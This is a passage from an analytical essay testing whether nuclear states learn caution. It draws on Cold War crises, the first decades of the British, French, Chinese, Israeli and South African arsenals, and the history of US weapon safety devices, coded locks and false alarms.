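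The second alert came during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. When Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire, American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide. Brezhnev sent no troops, and Soviet leaders chose not to respond with a nuclear alert. Bell and Miller conclude from the episode that Washington still used its nuclear forces to coerce. The episode is also evidence of Soviet caution, which one would not expect from Weber's account. Bell and Miller add that the Carter administration reportedly considered using tactical nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran.

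War plans changed less than diplomacy. In 1960 Strategic Air Command had prepared a single strike of 2,164 megatons that would hit China along with the Soviet Union, because it treated the two as one bloc. Both superpowers later developed smaller options, but until the end of the Cold War both kept plans to use nuclear weapons first. A limited option gives a president an alternative to destroying a continent, but Bell and Miller stress that a limited strike is easier to order.

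They find that the two countries learned least about mutual vulnerability. The United States kept working on weapons that could destroy Soviet forces before launch and on defences against those that survived, and Moscow never fully gave up seeking superiority either. In 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty, Reagan announced a programme to defend the whole country against missiles.

A defender of Nye can reply that vulnerability restrained leaders whether or not their planners accepted it. Nye describes mutual assured destruction as "a fact, not a policy". He recalls that in 1979 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, predicted a steep rise in Soviet risk-taking because of American nuclear weakness, and says that the opposite happened. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, so the prediction was not as wrong as he suggests. A defender who makes this reply also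 gives up part of the hypothesis, because it attributes restraint to the leaders' situation rather than to learning.

### Able Archer and Gorbachev

According to a Hoover Institution commentary, détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, collapsed because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American reaction to it, and Washington's failure to ratify a second arms limitation treaty. By 1983 relations were worse than at any time since the early 1960s. That November, in an exercise called Able Archer, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

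According to Bell and Miller, the exercise led Soviet officials to consider seriously whether the United States was preparing a first strike. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and a secret 1990 review by American intelligence advisers took the danger seriously. Sceptics think the scare is largely a myth. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, argues that Soviet leaders understood it was an exercise. Gavin (2020) writes more generally in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since Cuba.

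There is stronger evidence that some intelligence and military officers were alarmed than that the Politburo was. If top leaders did expect an attack, the two countries came close to war through a misunderstanding 34 years after the first Soviet test, and nobody used the hotline to clear it up. That would count heavily against the hypothesis. If top leaders did not expect an attack, the critics lose one of their most dramatic examples. Either way, Reagan seems to have learned something. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to discover that many people at the top of the Soviet system were genuinely afraid of an American attack.

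The biggest change in Soviet beliefs came after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Doğan credits networks of Soviet and Western scientists, who had built up contacts since the 1950s and now had a Soviet leader willing to listen. Gorbachev reassessed Soviet defence needs and eventually let Eastern Europe leave Soviet control. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) cites this agreement as an example of past cooperation.

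This was complex learning, but it otherwise fits the hypothesis poorly. It took place almost four decades after the Soviet Union got the bomb, under a new leader who also had urgent economic reasons to cut military spending. It does suggest that a government can rethink its nuclear policy without first going through another crisis like the one over Cuba.

### The settlement in Europe

Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the calm after 1963 had little to do with nuclear weapons. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?* (The National Interest), he argues against Waltz, but the argument applies to Nye as well. Kennedy's advisers told him in September 1963 that the United States no longer had clear nuclear superiority. Trachtenberg reasons that this should have made Soviet policy tougher, as he thinks the first Soviet bomb did in 1949. In his view, it did not because by late 1963 the two sides had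 reached political understandings that West Germany would not have nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone.

This explains well why nobody issued another Berlin ultimatum. The quarrel over Germany had driven the worst crises before Cuba, and after 1963 neither side had much reason to reopen it. The test ban fits both Trachtenberg's account and Nye's, so it cannot help decide between them. It was a step toward nuclear restraint and also part of keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany.

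Nye could answer that the settlement was itself a result of learning. He counts the division of Germany and respect for spheres of influence among the rules of prudence that the superpowers worked out. They had disputed Berlin since 1948 and settled only after several frightening years. But if any political bargain between nuclear states counts as learning, no settlement could serve as a rival explanation.

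A better answer is that the superpowers also showed restraint where the settlement did not apply. It gave neither navy a reason to stop mock attacks at sea, and it did not cover the Middle East, where the superpowers backed opposite sides in 1973 but kept their forces from fighting each other. Alexander George, whom Doğan discusses, thought the two countries had a fairly firm rule against starting military action against each other's forces. He found that they were good at avoiding crises in Europe but much less successful in the Third World. This fits a combination of the two accounts, in which the settlement removed the main cause of crises and learned caution limited those that still broke out elsewhere.

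Détente had collapsed by the early 1980s, but the hotline, the sea agreement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all survived, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to improve the hotline. A defender of Nye can fairly say that this cooperation no longer depended on good relations.

### Luck and crisis management

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who studies nuclear near misses, makes a different objection. He thinks officials drew a bad lesson from Cuba. They took the peaceful outcome as proof that skilled leaders can control a nuclear crisis, and they ignored the role of luck. Bell and Miller cite his conclusion that officials learned little about the limits of control even from this crisis.

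The state of knowledge in 1963 supports him. American officials did not know about the tactical warheads in Cuba or the argument on B-59, and Kennedy had hidden the Jupiter promise even from Vice President Johnson. Most people therefore believed that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. They drew their lesson from a false account, and studying that account further would not have corrected it.

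Kennedy was less confident. A fiftieth-anniversary column in The Moscow Times (2012) says that the risk of losing control weighed heavily on him and made him more prudent than some of his advisers wanted. Nye's defenders can add that governments convinced of their own control would have had little reason to sign an accidents agreement. But the agreements do not settle the matter, because leaders who trust crisis-management tools such as the hotline may be more willing to enter a crisis. Nixon's alert of 1969 suggests that at least one president thought he could raise the nuclear risk and lower it again at will.

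Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, shows how long it could take to learn the lesson about luck. Soon after the crisis he reportedly said that strategy no longer existed, only crisis management. Hermann writes in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that in 1987 McNamara urged the next president to seek agreements that would make crises less dangerous. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara heard about the Soviet tactical warheads. In a documentary released in 2003, 35 years after he left the Pentagon, he said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

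## Britain, France, China, Israel and South Africa as new nuclear states, 1952–1991

McNamara and his colleagues learned whatever they did about nuclear crises by going through one. Britain, France, China, Israel and South Africa also built nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but only China went on to have a crisis in which its leaders fled the capital because they feared a nuclear attack. If every new nuclear state must learn caution from its own crisis, China should have become noticeably more careful after that crisis, and the other four should have stayed dangerous for much longer.

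| State | First decade | Most serious confrontation in those years | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1952–62 | Suez, 1956 | Firmer in keeping commitments; scholars dispute whether it was also more aggressive |
| France | 1960–70 | None of its own with a nuclear rival | More independent of its allies, but fought less |
| China | 1964–74 | Border fighting with the Soviet Union, 1969 | Much the same until late 1969, then more careful with Moscow |
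| Israel | About 1967–77 | Attack by Egypt and Syria, 1973 | No clear change |
| South Africa | About 1979–89 | War in Angola, 1987–88 | No clear change until it made peace and disarmed |

### Britain and France inside an alliance

Britain tested its first nuclear device in 1952 but could not deliver a bomb until 1955. In *Beyond Emboldenment*, Bell (2015) compares British foreign policy shortly before and after 1955. He divides the common idea that nuclear weapons embolden a state into separate kinds of behaviour. He finds that Britain stood firmer when challenged, gave more support to its junior allies and acted more independently of the United States. He does not find that it became more aggressive, took on new interests or became more willing to compromise.

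In *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to Bell, Michael Cohen argues that the same evidence does show aggression, at least for limited aims and over the short term. Britain's attack on Egypt in 1956, a year after it had a usable bomb, seems to fit this reading, but Britain had used force in the Middle East for decades without nuclear weapons, and its leaders might well have attacked anyway. The lessons they drew from Suez were also mainly about the United States, whose financial pressure had helped to stop them. Later British governments were reluctant to fight a major war that Washington opposed, and they would have had the same reason for caution without a bomb.

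France exploded its first device in February 1960 in the Algerian Sahara, while it was fighting a war to keep Algeria. In April 1961 four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up the colony. Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons*, recounts that engineers were preparing a fourth device at the desert test site at the time. One of the rebels, General Maurice Challe, asked the officer in charge, General Jean Thiry, to delay the test, while Paris ordered him to go ahead. Thiry hesitated for about a day. By one account, an engineer then drove the core of the device to the test tower in a small Citroën while a heavily guarded convoy set off empty. Thiry's team detonated the device at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the coup had collapsed, and it produced only a small fraction of the planned yield.

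Tertrais doubts that the rebels could have used the device, which was not a deliverable weapon and had to be assembled with machinery in the tower. He thinks de Gaulle hurried the test mainly to display his authority. Still, rebels from France's own army had seriously challenged control over a nuclear device fourteen months after the first French explosion. The next year de Gaulle proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he believed he needed that legitimacy to hold sole authority over nuclear weapons.

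French diplomacy grew bolder in the 1960s, but France fought less. It left Algeria in 1962 and NATO's integrated military command in 1966, though it stayed in the alliance. De Gaulle had outlined much of this policy in a speech in November 1959, before France's first nuclear test, so the bomb supported a policy he had already chosen.

France does not seem to have avoided a crisis by studying the Cuban missile crisis. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas examines how the French have interpreted that crisis and finds France a particularly acute case of overconfidence about controlling nuclear crises. American protection is a simpler explanation for why France avoided one. Moscow had little to gain from confronting Britain or France separately while American forces protected them, and neither country had its own territorial dispute with the Soviet Union.

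### Plans to attack China's programme

China had no such protector by the time it tested. Mao Zedong had authorized a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, because he believed that even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. The Soviet Union began to withdraw its help in 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American documents to show how seriously the US government considered stopping the programme by force.

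One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was looking for ways to prevent one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of measures ranging from sabotage and blockade to a nuclear strike on a single Chinese target. LeMay, the acting chairman and former head of Strategic Air Command, advised that open force was unrealistic, though he thought it would work better with Soviet cooperation.

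Kennedy tried to get that cooperation in July, when he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest. His own record did not fit this claim, since he had threatened Britain with rockets and put missiles in Cuba.

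In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed flying commandos in to attack China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could travel that far without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, which had been based on hope. What he had learned from that failure was simple learning, because he wanted a better plan but still wanted to stop the Chinese bomb. He was cautious toward Moscow after October 1962, but he did not extend that caution to Beijing.

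Late in 1963, a State Department official, Robert Johnson, took a calmer view, expecting a nuclear-armed China to cause much the same problems as before, such as military probing, small border wars and support for revolutionaries. He concluded that American policy needed no change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives his work a great deal of credit. Burr and Richelson write only that State Department analysts may have helped to discourage an attack. President Lyndon Johnson also faced an election, had no Soviet partner for an attack and strongly wanted to avoid war with China. He let the test go ahead, and an expert committee he appointed afterwards did not recommend attacking China's nuclear sites.

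### A live warhead and the Cultural Revolution

China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not launch the assault on its neighbours that Kennedy had feared, and Robert Johnson's forecast proved much more accurate than the president's.

China's handling of its nuclear weapons was less reassuring. In October 1966 its new missile force fired a medium-range missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over inhabited areas, from Gansu province to western Xinjiang. Nie Rongzhen, who led the nuclear programme, said that if the warhead had exploded early or missed the target area, the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Stokes, in the same volume as Tertrais's study, links the test to pressure from political radicals and says that it looked unauthorized to some people.

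The radicals belonged to the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, which had begun in May 1966. By September the engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, had split into rival factions. In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had the group intercepted. The regional commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the test site himself if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards, the movement's young militants. On 23 February troops retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai's capital killed 169 civilians. Premier Zhou Enlai put the province under martial law in March and sent the army to take over the weapons factory. By June there was enough order for China to test its first hydrogen bomb at the Xinjiang site.

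By 1969 the army had begun moving the central warhead store from Qinghai to a mountainous county in Shaanxi. Stokes thinks the unrest of the Cultural Revolution may explain the move, but planners had picked out the new area as early as 1958, and it was farther from the Soviet border. He is more confident that the Cultural Revolution helps explain why China continued to keep most warheads in one place, separate from the missile units. If so, China did learn from a danger created by its own politics in its first decade as a nuclear state.

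### The border fighting of 1969

On 2 March 1969, less than five years after China got the bomb, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the river that divides the two countries. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the decision and made China neither bolder nor more cautious. Mao wanted to show that China would resist Soviet bullying, after Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. At least one Russian scholar thinks instead that the new weapon had made Mao bold, as a reader of the learning hypothesis might expect.

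China's nuclear arsenal was too small to give Mao much reason for boldness. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. In November 1968 Mao told a visiting Australian communist that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power" and would have to fight with conventional weapons.

Soviet forces fought back on 15 March, and Moscow began to hint at nuclear attack in articles and broadcasts while proposing talks. Beijing dismissed the threats and the offers. Soviet officials then asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The National Security Archive has published a record of a KGB officer asking an American this question. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries. Chinese leaders now took the threat seriously. They ordered mobilization along the border and told city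 residents to dig shelters. On 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport.

China's leaders still feared an attack after agreeing to talk. They noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike and came to suspect that the negotiations were cover for one. They expected an attack around the airport meeting, then on the national holiday of 1 October, and then when the Soviet negotiators arrived later that month. Gerson describes how they treated each quiet day as further proof that an attack was coming. Mao left for central China. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, ordered the nuclear forces to prepare for launch without first getting Mao's approval, although he insisted that only Mao could authorize firing. His order included a type of missile not yet in service. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's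 *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The negotiators landed safely, and talks began on 20 October.

Moscow probably did not intend a nuclear attack on China. A Soviet defector said that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear strike and that another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned it would mean world war. Gerson finds no evidence that the leadership seriously planned a nuclear strike, though it may have given more thought to a conventional one. China tried to deter both kinds of attack by threatening a long ground war, a prospect that worried Soviet leaders more than China's few missiles did.

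The 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict partly supports the idea that a crisis teaches caution. Chinese leaders went from ignoring Soviet threats to negotiating within a few weeks. Their forces had not changed, so fear is the likely cause, as it was for Khrushchev in 1962. China did not fight the Soviet Union on that scale again. But its caution had limits, since in 1979 it invaded Vietnam, which had a treaty with Moscow.

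The most restrained parts of China's nuclear policy also predated the 1969 crisis, so China cannot have learned them from it. On the day of its first test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its force was small before 1969 and stayed small for decades, until its recent build-up. Narang and Sagan describe China in the Cold War as content with a minimal retaliatory force, which let it stay unallied with either superpower.

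Soviet behaviour in 1969 is harder for the hypothesis to explain. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear state for 20 years and had gone through the Cuban missile crisis, yet it was the side that made nuclear threats in the border dispute with China. The threats got China to negotiate, and an experienced state could take that as a reason to use them again.

### Steadier relations with Washington

China's relations with the United States improved soon afterwards. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, secretly visited Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. In *Proliferation & Instability*, an undergraduate thesis, Sagerstrom (2019) argues that an established nuclear state feels most threatened just before a newcomer's first test and then gradually relaxes. His case study of Washington and Beijing fits this pattern well, but his statistical tests give it little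 support.

American officials did some learning too. Burr and Richelson suggest that the Chinese test may have sped up the rapprochement with China, because Nixon thought the country's nuclear potential made a new approach necessary. By then American officials had also had several years to see that a nuclear-armed China was not attacking its neighbours.

Shared hostility to Moscow explains the timing better. American policy toward China changed little for several years after the 1964 test, and the opening came soon after the border war. In November 1969 Kissinger told colleagues that the United States should stay out of the Sino-Soviet dispute but could still lean toward China in ways such as promoting trade. China's relations with the Soviet Union stayed bad, and the border talks produced no conclusive settlement for more than a decade. That China's relations calmed with the United States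 but not with the Soviet Union points to a political cause.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

By most accounts, Israel assembled its first crude devices around the time of the June 1967 war. In 1969, Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons and that the United States would stop pressing Israel to give them up.

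Israel was restrained with its nuclear weapons but used conventional force boldly. Early in 1970 its aircraft bombed targets deep inside Egypt, and the Soviet Union sent air defence units to protect its ally. That July Israeli pilots shot down several Soviet-piloted fighters. Nuclear weapons probably contributed little to this boldness, since Israel had favoured such attacks before it had them.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on land that Israel had captured in 1967, although both had reason to suspect that Israel had nuclear weapons. Israel's handling of those weapons in the first days of the war is still disputed. Time magazine reported in 1976 that Israel had assembled thirteen bombs. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that Israel readied nuclear weapons partly to make the United States send arms. Arnan Azaryahu, a ministerial aide, recalled decades later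 that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Prime Minister Golda Meir had refused.

Israel has not released records that would show which account is correct. If Azaryahu remembered correctly, a leader who had never faced a nuclear crisis chose caution while her army was losing ground. If Hersh was right, Israel used its arsenal to pressure a friendly government, which is closer to the risky behaviour that the hypothesis predicts for new nuclear states.

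### South Africa's decision to disarm

South Africa completed six bombs during the 1980s. It planned to keep them secret unless Soviet-backed forces seriously threatened the country. It would then tell Western governments privately and, if they did not help, test a bomb openly. Meanwhile it raided neighbouring states and fought Angolan and Cuban troops in Angola, where it had first intervened in 1975, before it had a weapon. During heavy fighting there in 1987, officials returned to an unused test site in the Kalahari desert and did some work on it, but they never carried out a test.

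An agreement in December 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia, which South Africa controlled, to become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president the next year and ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa finished the work and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, saying that the threat had receded and that the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Sceptics suspect that his government also did not want a Black majority government to inherit the weapons.

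South Africa's decision to give up the bomb may not have been learning in Levy's sense, because the country's circumstances had changed enormously. It still resembles complex learning, since it meant abandoning the belief that South Africa needed the bomb. In a later book on the United States, Britain and South Africa, Bell argues that states use nuclear weapons to pursue their own political priorities, so the weapons do not embolden all states in the same way. This fits South Africa, which built the bomb when it felt besieged and gave it up when it wanted to end its isolation.

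### Why four of the five had no comparable crisis

A new nuclear state does not seem bound to go through its own version of the Cuban missile crisis. Britain, France, Israel and South Africa all avoided one, and China had adopted much of its nuclear restraint before its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. The reasons are less clear.

Protection by allies explains the British and French cases well. It explains Israel's less well, since Israel had American arms but no defence treaty, and it doesn't explain South Africa's at all. New nuclear states may have learned from the experience of others, but there is little evidence that they did, and the French case suggests that a government can watch the Cuban crisis closely and end up overconfident.

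Small arsenals may have discouraged risky military action, since a state with six bombs or ten vulnerable missiles could not expect to win a nuclear confrontation with a superpower. But Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he felt weak, so a small force does not reliably make a leader careful. Modest aims seem to be the best explanation for the three states outside the main alliances. Mao wanted prestige and protection from coercion, Israel wanted a last resort, and South Africa wanted a way to get the West to intervene on its behalf. None of these aims required a nuclear confrontation. If that is the main reason for their restraint, it is little evidence for or against learning, and a new nuclear state with larger ambitions might behave quite differently.

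The early years were still dangerous for China and Israel, partly because of what their opponents did. Gerson suggests that a new nuclear state's rivals also go through a learning period, because they do not yet know how it will behave. In 1969, Moscow may have assumed that the bomb had emboldened Mao, when it had apparently played no part in his decision. Such a mistake could start a nuclear crisis even if the new state were cautious from the start.

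## Learning to keep the weapons safe and passing it on, 1950–2022

Engineers and military staffs must keep a bomb from going off in a burning aircraft and a junior officer from firing one alone, because a leader's caution can't prevent either. Their record is a separate test of the learning hypothesis. If experience makes nuclear states safer, they should learn from accidents to build and handle their weapons better. A new nuclear state should also be able to learn this without having accidents of its own, if other states can pass on their lessons.

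### Bombs that could survive a crash

Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, dates the first recorded American nuclear weapon accident to 13 February 1950, when the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped its weapon into the Pacific and bailed out. Four similar accidents followed that year. None could have caused a nuclear explosion, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call these early designs "separables".

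In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and safer for the people who handled them, but an accident could now, in principle, cause a nuclear explosion. Safety depended on switches that kept electrical power away from the detonators. Many had a small motor that turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. A crew member was supposed to supply that power deliberately, but a loose wire could also supply it. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure but could not reliably distinguish a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft from one dropped on a target.

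On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb shattered when it hit the ground, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wrote in 1969 that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the parachuted bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", had prevented a detonation. Jones also knew of flights on which a short circuit or a mistake had left the same kind of switch enabled.

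The arsenal became safer slowly. Weaver attributes this to overconfidence, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, and to a conflict between two aims: a weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. Any part added to prevent an accident can also fail and turn the weapon into a dud, which is why the Army resisted a new safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

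Officials also disagreed about how much risk to accept. An early Defense Department study assumed that Americans would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a limit of one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in 100,000 years, and one atomic bomb explosion in 125 years. In 1968 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set standards that are essentially still in force. Before a weapon receives its arming signal, the chance that faulty parts will cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident.

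Experience alone could not show whether a weapon met Walske's standard. About thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of an explosion in any one accident is below roughly one in ten. Sandia's engineers saw this problem and ran tests instead. They found that fire could melt a circuit board and connect wires that the designers had kept apart, and they put the ruined parts in a "burned board room" to convince visiting officials.

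The resulting designs put the critical parts behind a metal barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Switches called strong links guard the openings and respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire, so that the weapon is inoperable before the strong links give way. A modern weapon has two strong links, one that needs a coded signal from the operator and one that needs the motion of a real flight to a target. If each fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million. The calculation depends heavily on that independence, and a fire that defeats one link may defeat the other too.

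*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) dates the safer designs to between 1968 and 1972. By 1974 Sandia was questioning the safety of older weapons on aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off, but the Air Force kept one older type, a short-range missile, on its alert bombers until 1990. The engineers had learned the main lesson within about ten years of Goldsboro, but the Air Force took almost thirty to act on it fully.

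### What the accident counts measure

During the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. The Navy took until April to find a bomb that had fallen into the sea. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and all four of its bombs were lost in the fire. According to Weaver, the United States cancelled the airborne alert the next day.

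Bell and Miller report 19 American nuclear weapon accidents in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s, and one between 1970 and 1980. They treat the decline as some evidence of learning, but the number would also fall if the Air Force flew fewer armed bombers, even with no improvement in the weapons or the crews.

The drop from 12 accidents to one seems to have happened mostly because armed bombers had largely stopped flying. The one accident, at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, did not involve an aircraft. A repairman dropped a wrench socket down a missile silo, and it punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded more than eight hours later and killed one person, but the warhead remained intact.

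The drop from 19 to 12 would be better evidence of safer practice if there was as much armed flying in the 1960s as in the 1950s. That seems plausible, given the airborne alert, but a proper test would need the number of armed flights in each decade. The counts are also uncertain. Weaver gives more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents for 1951 to 1960 and writes that accidents became more frequent during the airborne alert.

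Simple counts also give an accident involving a bomb without its nuclear core the same weight as one involving a sealed bomb. Many 1950s accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, but the one at Goldsboro probably could have. The number of accidents may therefore have fallen while the worst of them became more dangerous.

Ending the airborne alert was still learning, though it was simple learning, since the Air Force wanted its bombers to survive an attack as much as before and kept many of them on ground alert. The change also took two crashes in two years, and by 1968 the United States had hundreds of long-range missiles, which made the flights less necessary.

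Serious lapses continued in both countries long after their first decades. Bell and Miller count three Soviet submarines that exploded or caught fire in the 1980s, at least two of them with nuclear weapons aboard. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it. The next year a fire in a Wyoming missile silo went unnoticed for five days, until a maintenance crew found traces of it.

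### Locks for the weapons in Europe

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization, rather than a safeguard against accidents. Four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order appears in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962.

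Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had described the available locks a week earlier. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. A higher headquarters could keep the numbers and send them out with the order to fire. Later PALs used longer codes, and some permanently disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

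Wiesner listed four possible purposes for the locks, in order of difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a war
- making a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it

He thought the first locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from using the weapons without authorization. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because the thieves would have time to work around them.

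The idea had come from a tour of NATO bases in late 1960 by members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised nuclear weapons for Congress. American law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons, but at one German airfield they found armed aircraft with German pilots in the cockpits and a lone young American sentry on guard. At a closed meeting in September 1962, transcribed in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962), the chairman, Chet Holifield, called this "just a token custody". He had worried about unstable allied governments, sabotage, and what he called "a Colonel's Revolt". Turkish officers had overthrown their government a few months before the tour.

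The timing was also partly due to a plan to supply more weapons to allied forces. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May officials told senior committee members of Kennedy's decision to resume supplying these forces with nuclear weapons. Better locks made that decision easier to defend. A safety device can lead a government to spread its weapons more widely, which offsets some of the safety gained.

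Soldiers had reasonable objections to the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The committee's members had found a base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The members wanted locks on weapons in allied countries but saw no need for them on American ships.

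The Cuban crisis apparently added urgency. On 22 March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks top priority for resources. Even so, the work ran well past August 1964, Wiesner's estimated completion date. When two NATO members came close to war in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons in Europe still had no locks, and the military needed about two more years to install them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes in its American silos to eight zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch, but the Air Force denied this.

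PALs are good evidence against the claim that nuclear states learn only through crises. Nobody had stolen or misused a weapon, and the committee saw the danger by visiting the bases and asking questions. But its members came from outside the military and had a legal right to inspect the bases. New nuclear states may well have no outsiders with that right.

### False alarms

Nuclear warning systems can also raise false alarms. On 9 November 1979 someone fed a training tape into a live computer at the North American warning centre in Colorado, and its displays showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 faulty computer chips caused more false alarms. Bell and Miller write that in 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a few minutes from waking President Carter to discuss a nuclear response. This may have happened in June 1980 instead, because the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning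 Washington time.

The Americans had seen a similar mistake before. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been confused by a satellite that came into view while they were running a test tape. In 1979 the warning system still allowed someone to mix test data with live data. After that year's alarm the military moved such tests to a separate site, which fixed that problem but not the one with the chips.

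On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and, against standard procedure, did not report it to his superiors as an attack.

Learned procedures helped to end the American scares of 1979 and 1980, when officers checked the warnings against other sensors, as they had trained to do, and found no missiles. In the Soviet case, Petrov's judgement mattered more than procedure. A more obedient officer would have passed the warning up during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, although his superiors might still have doubted it.

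### Waltz, Sagan and the small arsenal

Kenneth Waltz was not very worried by this kind of record. He argued that slow spread gives states time to learn, that any government would look after weapons that could lead to its own destruction, and that new nuclear states would start with only a few weapons to guard.

Scott Sagan, later co-editor of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, became Waltz's main opponent. He argued that leaders may want perfect safety and still not get it, because large organizations handle the weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he compared two theories of how organizations manage dangerous technology. According to the first, they can become almost perfectly reliable through backup systems, strict training, and learning from error. The second comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose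 parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Backup systems can even make matters worse by adding complexity. The United States had more money and experience than any other nuclear state, so its record should have favoured the first theory, but Sagan found that it fitted Perrow's better.

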